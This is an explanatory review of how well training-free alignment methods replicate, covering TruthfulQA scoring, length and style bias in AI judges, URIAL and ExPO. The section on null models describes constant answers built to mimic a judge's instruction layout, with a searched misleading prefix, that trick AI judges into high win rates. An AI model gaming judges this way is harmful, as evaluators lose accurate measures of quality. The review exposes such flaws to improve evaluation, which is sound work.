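# How Well Training-Free Alignment Improvements Hold Up Under Independent Replication

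## What counts as a training-free alignment method, and what counts as replicating one?

Training-free alignment methods aim to make a finished language model more helpful, truthful or safe without further training. Some average the parameters of several models. Others add a vector to a model's internal state while it runs, or change the rule for picking each word. Their inventors have reported large gains, mostly on a few models and benchmarks, and other researchers have since tried many of the methods on other models and benchmarks. To judge what they found, readers need to know what the methods do to a model and what a second test can establish about the first.

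### How a language model produces text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in current models, that are fixed in training and govern this computation. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular text, so they change with the input. Every layer produces a vector, which is a long list of activations, at every token position. The last layer turns its vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

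Decoding means choosing a token from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The same weights can therefore produce quite different text under different settings, so a comparison of two methods is hard to interpret if the settings aren't reported.

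Developers usually make a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers turns it into the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). Preference training then uses pairs of answers, each marked with the one that people or judges preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those preferences and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. All these stages use gradient training, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes a small change to the weights in the direction that would reduce the error, many thousands of times.

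### The four families

Model merging combines two or more fine-tuned models into one, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. This works only if those weights have matching roles in each model, so the models should come from the same pretrained checkpoint. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call this the most important single factor. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

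Weight extrapolation takes two checkpoints from one training history, such as an SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model made from it, and continues along the line from the earlier weights to the later ones, past the later checkpoint. It is meant to help when preference training moved the weights in a good direction but not far enough.

Steering changes a model's activations. Researchers commonly run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and average the difference between their activations at some layer. They then multiply this average, called a steering vector, by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations when it answers new prompts.

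Decoding-time contrast adjusts the model's token scores without changing its weights or activations. At each token, it compares the model's prediction with a weaker or deliberately damaged one (from a smaller model, an earlier layer or a blurred image, for instance) and favours tokens that the model's own prediction rates higher than the weaker one does. A plausibility constraint usually discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, because the contrast can otherwise promote absurd tokens.

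*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of these methods as having no training costs, needing little labelled data, and allowing the goal to change without retraining. Merging is arithmetic on model files, and a steering method may need only a few hundred examples. Users can easily undo the change by switching the vector off, returning to ordinary decoding or reloading the old checkpoint. However, contrastive decoding needs a second prediction for every token, and all four families need access to a model's weights, activations or logits, which companies that sell closed models rarely give in full.

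### Where the boundary runs

Surveys define training-free alignment differently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) limits the term to methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, which excludes merging and extrapolation. Pan and colleagues include prompting and the filtering of finished answers, have no category for merging, and include a method that trains a separate model to correct the original model's output. A better definition for the four families is a change to a finished model's weights, activations or decoding that needs no gradient training. This excludes prompting, which changes only the input, though a prompt is often the obvious baseline for a steering vector.

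Steering methods that find their vectors by gradient descent are borderline, because they train the vector but not the language model. Inference-time intervention, an influential steering method for truthfulness, is an intermediate case. It uses linear probes, which are small classifiers fitted to activations, to find the attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) whose activity best separates true from false answers (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024, *Steering*). It then shifts the activations in those heads. Merging and extrapolation are also borderline, because they need no training of their own but depend on training that others have already done.

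Nearly every method also has a strength setting, such as the multiplier on the vector, the length of the extrapolation step, or the proportions of a merge. Researchers usually choose it by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples, which is a light form of fitting. If those examples closely resemble the test, the chosen strength may work well only on that test. If researchers choose it using the test questions themselves, part of the reported gain comes from selection. The setting also complicates replication. A replicator who keeps the published strength may be using the wrong value for a new model, while one who tunes it again is testing the method rather than the published configuration. Both approaches are legitimate, but they can give different results.

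### Five ways to check a reported gain

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" from six contexts and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery even swapped its own two definitions at one point, so it is clearer to say what the tester did. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) offers a useful criterion, which is that a study replicates a claim if a positive outcome would raise confidence in the claim and a negative outcome would lower it. Nosek and Errington see this, rather than repeating a procedure, as the essence of replication.

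**Rerunning the original code** on the original data tests whether the published procedure produces the published number. It can expose a missing setting or a lucky random seed, but it can take considerable work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which repeated a study of how language models handle facts, required substantial changes to many of the original scripts before they ran. A rerun cannot expose a flaw in the comparison itself, because it repeats the same comparison. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of metric learning, where papers had changed network layers and optimisers along with the technique they were promoting. This made the effect sizes misleadingly large, and a faithful rerun would have reproduced them.

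**Reanalysing the original data** means calculating results differently from the saved answers, scores or benchmark items. A second team might drop faulty questions, add error bars, or adjust for answer length when an AI judge did the scoring. This takes few resources and can reveal another explanation for a gain, but it provides no evidence about models the original study didn't run.

**Extending the test to new models or tasks** comes closest to what a prospective user wants to know. Success is informative because a fluke would be unlikely to carry over, but failure is harder to interpret. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed with frog hearts that nerves signal chemically. Later attempts to repeat his experiment failed because he had used winter frogs and the others used summer frogs, whose hearts respond much less. Similarly, if a steering vector does nothing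 on a newer model, the method may depend on a condition that model doesn't meet, or the original gain may have been chance. The failure counts for more when the first paper stated which models the method should work on. Such work seems to be scarce. Of 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning that Raff and colleagues reviewed, 16.8% dealt mainly with whether another team could rerun existing code and only 4.0% with whether existing code gives similar results on new data.

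**Testing against a matched control** checks where a gain comes from. The control is an intervention of the same size or form without the supposedly active ingredient, such as a random vector of equal length in place of a steering vector, or a decoding rule that keeps the plausibility constraint and drops the contrast. Loftus and colleagues describe a study of code-writing models in which the real vector beat a random one almost everywhere. If the random vector had done as well, users would still have seen the improvement, but the explanation would have been wrong and would have given no reason to expect the method to work elsewhere. Beating a control on one model is little evidence that a vector will work on others, because the same vector can fail on the next model.

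**A baseline row in a rival method's paper** is probably the most common form of later evidence. Such rows are weak independent tests of the older method. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from graph data. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for the same method. Some of those mismatches may come from different test protocols, which the extraction could not always tell apart, but the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of the cases, using the better published score closed at least half the distance to the best known result.

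Research on SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, shows a similar pattern. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that new variants beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but that the gains shrank in independent studies once experimenters used strong learning algorithms and tuned the decision threshold. Both fields are outside language modelling, but *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. It found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup.

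A low baseline row may mean that the method does not generalize, or that a rival ran it at a default strength on a model for which nobody had tuned it. A high row may be copied from the original paper rather than newly measured. Most such rows fail Nosek and Errington's test for a replication, because a poor score for the older method would be expected whether or not its gain was real. A row deserves more weight if the rival ran the older method, tuned it as carefully as the new one and reported how, and more still if the testers had no method of their own to promote. It also deserves some extra weight when the older method wins, since that result goes against the interest of the researchers who reported it.

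The untreated model's reported score needs the same scrutiny, because an unduly low starting score inflates the gain just as an unduly high final score does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning case in which replicators saw no improvement because the original work had understated how well the models did before the extra training.

### TruthfulQA and its several scores

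Much of the evidence on truthfulness methods comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to imitate human text may have learned the same misconceptions. In the main task, the model writes a free answer under greedy decoding and human raters judge it. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also rated informativeness.

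Researchers often use the multiple-choice version because it needs no raters. In its original form the model never receives a list of options. The tester feeds it the question followed by one reference answer, records the probability that the model assigns to that answer, and repeats this for every other reference answer. Two scores follow:

- **MC1** uses one correct answer and several false ones. The question scores 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.
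- **MC2** allows several correct answers. The score is the summed probability of the true answers divided by the summed probability of all answers, true and false.

Suppose the true answers get probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.03 and 0.01. MC2 is then 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. If the answer at 0.02 is the designated correct one for MC1, the question scores 0 because a false answer has a higher probability, 0.03. Both scores use prewritten answers, so a method can raise them by shifting probability among those answers while the model's own free answers stay much the same. Scores are also subject to noise. With 817 questions, an MC1 score near 40% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.4 points either way, although the margin on the difference between two methods is usually narrower when both answer the same questions.

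Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had been given no examples from it, and for their own baselines they also ruled out tuning prompts or settings on its questions. Some later work departs from this. Inference-time intervention, for example, fits its probes on TruthfulQA answers, though it holds some questions back for the test. Many testers also began to show the model all the options at once and ask it to choose, which lets it pick the odd one out without knowing the answer. In 2025 the benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and the creators concluded that past results were probably valid.

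The new version also has weaknesses. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations, but not the question. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Most of that came from negation, which is partly to be expected in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no". Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on the answer pairs alone and reached 83%. They add that a model that could use such a shortcut may not use it when it sees the question. The worry is slightly different for an intervention, because a steering vector built from true and false answers could pick up "begins with a denial" along with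 "is true", and either would raise the multiple-choice score.

A results table that lists only "TruthfulQA" doesn't show how the score was measured. The score could come from human ratings of free answers, an AI judge's ratings, MC1, MC2, a choice from a list shown to the model, or the newer binary choice. In a small comparison on a single model, Pan and colleagues used the same questions to measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

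## How much of a higher score from an AI judge is length or style?

Multiple-choice benchmarks such as TruthfulQA need a known right answer, and most requests to a chatbot don't have one. To measure general helpfulness, researchers therefore often use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Judges are quick and cheap, but they tend to rate long, neatly formatted answers higher. A merge, a steering vector or a new decoding rule can change the length and formatting of a model's answers, so the model's score may rise even if its answers are no more correct or useful.

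### How three benchmarks compute a score

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

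*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In the usual version, GPT-4 is the judge and scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a rival answer.

Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard for short, has 500 difficult and mostly technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected them from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once in each order. A Bradley-Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 judgments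 into a win rate by giving each chatbot a strength and using the difference between two strengths to determine how often one should beat the other.

Researchers trust these benchmarks largely because they agree with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But people like long answers too, so high agreement doesn't rule out a length bias. AlpacaEval at first didn't control for length because the human raters in its data showed a similar bias. Dubois and colleagues report that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's bias to a degree that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

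### Why longer answers tend to win

A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more information. To test whether judges favor length alone, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original one. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 failed 8.7% of the time, or on two of the 23 answers. Better judges therefore seem less likely to prefer crudely padded answers.

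Judges are less resistant to ordinary wordiness. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise while including all necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. Its AlpacaEval win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a training-free method could produce the same kind of gain merely by making a model wordier.

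### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's existing preferences. Since the baseline model is always the same, its own parameters can be folded into the tested model's, and the regression becomes:

win probability = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(*d* / *s*) + ψ · γ )

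The logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)), converts any number *t* into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones. The sum inside it has three terms:

- θ is the quality of the tested model relative to the baseline, whatever the instruction.
- φ · tanh(*d* / *s*) is the effect of length. The tested answer is longer than the baseline's by *d*, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The tanh function flattens out towards 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the last. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for this model.
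- ψ · γ is the effect of the instruction. The number γ, which all models share, is higher for instructions that the baseline handles relatively badly, and ψ measures how closely the tested model follows that pattern.

The length-controlled win rate is the average probability across all instructions, recomputed without the length term. Removing that term treats the two answers as equally long, because *d* would then be zero and tanh(0) is zero.

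For example, suppose a benchmark has only two instructions, a coding question with a γ of 0.5 and an essay question with a γ of −0.5. Let θ be −0.4, φ be 0.8 and ψ be 1, and suppose the tested model's answers to both questions are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, for each question.

| Instruction | Sum with length term | Win probability | Sum without it | Win probability |
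|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.71 | 67.0% | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| Essay | −0.29 | 42.8% | −0.90 | 28.9% |
| Average | | 54.9% | | 40.7% |

The model appears to beat the baseline until the adjustment removes its advantage in length.

The length adjustment can also raise scores on the real leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. A raw figure from one paper therefore can't be compared with a length-controlled figure from another. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but with so few models the evidence for an improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07).

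The experiment with wordy prompts gives an idea of how much of a gain can be length. These are the win rates Dubois and colleagues measured with ordinary prompts and with a request for as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate | Change | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 → 64.3 | +14.3 | 50.0 → 51.6 | +1.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 → 24.4 | +8.7 | 25.3 → 30.3 | +5.0 |
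| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 → 23.2 | +7.4 | 30.2 → 33.8 | +3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 18.3 → 24.6 | +6.3 | 23.7 → 23.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.8 | +3.6 | 19.3 → 22.0 | +2.7 |

After adjusting for length, almost all of the gain disappears for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, while between about half and three quarters of it remains for the other three. The extra detail may have improved those three models' answers, or the adjustment may have missed part of the bias. No fixed percentage can be taken off a raw gain to correct for length, so a paper has to report both the raw and adjusted figures, as the paper introducing ExPO, a form of weight extrapolation, did.

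### What the adjustment cannot remove

The regression estimates the effect of length from how the length difference varies across instructions. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate its effect from θ. Because Dubois and colleagues also added a weak penalty on large values of φ, much of the model's advantage would then count as quality.

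Dubois and colleagues added the penalty because someone could inflate a model's length-controlled win rate by cutting its answers to a few characters, except where they were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the short answers' bad results to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9% without the penalty and still 12.2% with it.

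Adjusting for length can also discard part of a real improvement if a model writes more because it explains its reasoning and the explanation helps the reader. The adjustment corrects only for length, so headings, tone and factual errors that the judge overlooks still affect the score.

### Formatting and tone

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) extended the same idea to formatting, using people's votes on Chatbot Arena instead of an AI judge's. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. With all four controlled,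 GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that these results are observational and that length may correlate with real quality.

Li and colleagues applied the same control to Arena-Hard and tested it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Prompting the model to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, so the advantage was gone. A version prompted to use more formatting scored about the same as the ordinary one without style control, but only 34.9 with it. That looks like overcorrection, since the judge had barely rewarded the formatting.

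*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had Arena-Hard's judge rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across four judge models, the style rating's correlation with the overall score averaged 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence that style drives the overall score than it looks, because the same judge gave both the overall score and the individual ratings, and a judge that prefers an answer overall may rate it highly on everything.

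Their second experiment is more convincing. They changed all of their top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had a judge, GPT-4o-mini, score them again. Reversing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions not to drop any facts, lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Most users would surely mind a false fact more than a shorter answer.

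Some of this leniency may come from judges being unable to spot the mistake, which adjusting for style can't fix. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers to hard questions where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging prompt, picked the correct answer 56.57% of the time, not far above guessing.

Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. DPO more than doubled one model's Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8. The model's average on safety benchmarks rose from 43.9 to 48.9, its score for following instructions rose by less than the margin of error, and its score for world knowledge fell slightly, from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge may still have been right to prefer the new answers, since judges and knowledge tests measure different things and the new answers may have been more pleasant to read. Feuer and colleagues tested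 only Arena-Hard and advise against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases.

People share some of these preferences. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post from LMArena, the organisation that took over Chatbot Arena, also controls for the number of emojis in an answer and its positive or negative tone. A regression can correct only for features that have been measured, and the list of those features is still growing.

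Most of the experiments on AI judges described here used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may well be better at noticing errors and padding, just as GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. But many published gains for training-free methods were measured with the same older judges, so the biases described here are directly relevant to those gains.

### A constant answer that beats real models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a judge can also give high scores for reasons that have little to do with a preference for length or style. They built "null models", which return the same text for every question. Text that only praised itself or asked for a high mark had a win rate below 1% on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge mistook part of the answer for the material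 it was supposed to compare, reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a misleading opening string, found by an automated search on public instructions rather than the benchmark's own, raised this to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The raw win rate was lower, at 76.9%. The constant answer was short, and the length adjustment gave it credit for that.

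No merge or steering vector would produce such text by accident, so null models don't explain any gain reported for a training-free method. They do show that a high score alone doesn't prove the answers are good. Anyone who read a few of the outputs would have noticed the problem immediately, which is a good reason for papers to publish their outputs.

### URIAL and its retest

URIAL is a prompt that makes a base model behave like a chat assistant. Prompts are not among the four families of training-free methods, but URIAL's history shows how style, decoding and the choice of benchmark can all affect a single result.

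In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers written by Llama-2-7B's chat version and checked, token by token, what the base model would have chosen. Its top choice was the same in 77.7% of positions. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a list, along with safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues reasoned that if preference training mostly teaches style, a few examples of the style might be enough. Their method, URIAL, therefore puts a short set of rules and three fixed questions with example answers before the user's request. The example answers greet the user, usually set out numbered points and end with a friendly summary.

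"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested URIAL on its own selection of 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official chat version, and Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its official chat version, averaging 4.33 compared with 4.47.

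Length explains little of the result for Llama-2-70B. URIAL scored higher than the chat version even though its answers averaged 171 words and the chat version's averaged 258. The base model with a plain template and no examples wrote answers about as long as URIAL's, averaging 167 words, but scored only 3.33. Length is a more plausible factor for Mistral, where URIAL's answers were about 20% longer than the chat version's. Style is harder to rule out, because engagement was one of the criteria and the examples were written to be engaging.

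Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with official chat versions on MT-Bench, using nine base models. In all nine pairs the chat version had the higher average. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

| Base model | First question: URIAL | First question: chat version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: chat version |
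|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL still beat the chat versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the two models for which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had claimed a win. The original finding therefore held up on a different benchmark, but it did not extend to newer models, partly because their chat versions were better. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, URIAL's score on the first question barely changed, while the chat version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96.

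The retest is less independent than it appears, because Zhao and colleagues ran only Mixtral-8x22B and GPT-4 themselves and took the other seven URIAL scores from the URIAL team's own code repository. But the URIAL team had no reason to make its own method look worse.

The follow-up scores are probably low because every example in the prompt stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

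They also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings. The URIAL team had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. By default, MT-Bench uses no repetition penalty and varies the temperature by topic. With URIAL's settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, and adding the URIAL prompt raised the score to 7.00. Comparing URIAL under its own settings with a base model under MT-Bench's defaults would have credited the examples with an improvement that came from decoding. The settings barely changed the chat version's scores.

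Zhao and colleagues altered the examples to see what they contribute. In this experiment, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.52 with no examples and 6.99 with the normal ones. It still scored 6.94 with the questions deleted and only the answers left, so it seems to learn mainly from what an answer looks like. But style alone wasn't enough, because the score fell to 6.24 when they paired each question with an answer to a different question of the same type, which kept the style appropriate but made the content wrong. With answers to a different type of question, the score fell to 4.13.

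On AlpacaEval 2.0, URIAL's length-controlled win rates were 8.22% with Mistral-7B v0.2 and 7.28% with Llama-3.1-8B. Dubois and colleagues had measured 19.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.9% for Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chat model. Zhao and colleagues then searched 100 further examples for the one that most improved the MT-Bench score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen example also raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 8.61%. For Mistral, it raised the MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.52 but lowered the length-controlled win rate to 7.53%.

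## Does weight extrapolation help once length is controlled and other tasks are tried?

Weight extrapolation takes the change in a model's weights from an earlier checkpoint to a later one and continues in the same direction. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to twelve chat models under the name ExPO and found that it raised the scores of all twelve. A peer-reviewed version followed in July 2025 as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. The 2024 version reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, so readers can check how much of the gain comes from length. It also includes several experiments on where the method fails.

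### The formula and the argument for it

Let θ0 be the weights of the SFT checkpoint and θ1 the weights after preference training. Zheng and colleagues started from the observation that a blend of two such models usually performs somewhere between them. They then supposed that θ1 is itself a blend, of θ0 and an unknown better model θ2:

θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ2

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the way from θ0 to θ2 that training has covered. Solving for θ2, and writing α for 1/γ − 1, gives the ExPO formula:

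θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0)

If preference training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, extrapolating with an α of 0.5 moves it to 0.53. Choosing this α assumes that training moved the weight two thirds as far as it should have.

The algebra doesn't show that θ2 is any better than θ1. For that, Zheng and colleagues define Ω(θ) as the degree to which a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, and approximate it near θ1 by a straight line:

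Ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ1) + α ∇Ω(θ1) · Δθ

Δθ is the change that training made, θ1 − θ0, and the gradient ∇Ω(θ1) points in the direction in which Ω rises fastest. The last term is positive if Ω was still rising along the direction of training when training stopped. ExPO therefore depends on the model being undertrained. Zheng and colleagues think undertraining is common because preference training usually penalises a model for straying far from its SFT checkpoint, and because preference labels on whole answers are a noisy signal.

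The benefit of extrapolation should rise and then fall as α grows, and undertrained models should gain most. For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its quality is −(*w* − 3)², which peaks at *w* = 3. If training moves *w* from 0 to 2, quality rises from −9 to −1. Extrapolating with an α of 0.5 then moves *w* to 3, the peak. An α of 1 moves it to 4, where quality is −1 again, and an α of 2 moves it to 6, where quality is back to −9. If training had already moved *w* to 3, any extrapolation would have lowered quality.

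The direction Δθ also contains everything else the model learned from the preference data. In UltraFeedback, which several of the twelve models were trained on, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Extrapolation can therefore amplify a tendency to write long answers just as it amplifies helpfulness.

To choose α, Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, had each extrapolated model answer about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback instructions, and kept the value with the highest average score from an open reward model. None of the twelve models had been trained with that reward model, and the benchmark questions were not used to choose α. The procedure is sound, but it doesn't penalise length. For seven models the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have scored higher.

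### Results for the twelve models

The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, in percent, and the change in MT-Bench score. Some changes are 0.1 off the difference between the rounded scores beside them.

| Model | α | Raw win rate | Change | Length-controlled | Change | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | +3.8 | 10.0 → 13.6 | +3.6 | +0.02 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | +0.9 | 13.2 → 14.0 | +0.8 | +0.04 |
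| starling-7b-alpha | 0.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | +3.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | +1.2 | +0.09 |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | +3.0 | 25.8 → 26.4 | +0.7 | +0.08 |
| snorkel-7b | 0.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | +4.1 | 24.0 → 26.4 | +2.4 | +0.07 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | +3.5 | 36.0 → 37.8 | +1.8 | +0.37 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | +1.5 | 4.0 → 4.3 | +0.3 | +0.08 |
| internlm2-7b | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | +7.6 | 18.3 → 22.7 | +4.4 | +0.66 |
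| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | +10.1 | 24.9 → 27.2 | +2.4 | +0.13 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | 0.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | +3.0 | 10.2 → 11.7 | +1.5 | +0.03 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 0.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | +4.3 | 15.5 → 17.6 | +2.1 | +0.26 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | +7.6 | 21.2 → 25.7 | +4.5 | +0.24 |
| Average | | | +4.4 | | +2.1 | +0.17 |

Adjusting for length removes about half of the average gain. The largest raw gain, from internlm2-20b, shrinks the most, falling from 10.1 points to 2.4, while zephyr-7b-alpha keeps nearly all of its gain.

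Many of the length-controlled gains are small compared with sampling error. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 20%, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.8 percentage points if each judgment is counted as a win or a loss. The margin on the difference between two models is about the same if their results on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.5, and narrower if the correlation is higher. By this rough standard, only the gains for zephyr-7b-alpha, internlm2-7b and tulu-2-dpo-70b are distinguishable from noise.

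But all twelve changes are positive. If ExPO did nothing and each score was equally likely to go up or down, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The twelve results aren't fully independent, since the models share prompts, a judge and in some cases a family, but chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern. ExPO probably has a small real effect on the judge's preferences. It is less clear whether people would notice it, because the length adjustment doesn't correct for formatting or tone, and the MT-Bench gains are below 0.1 for seven of the twelve models.

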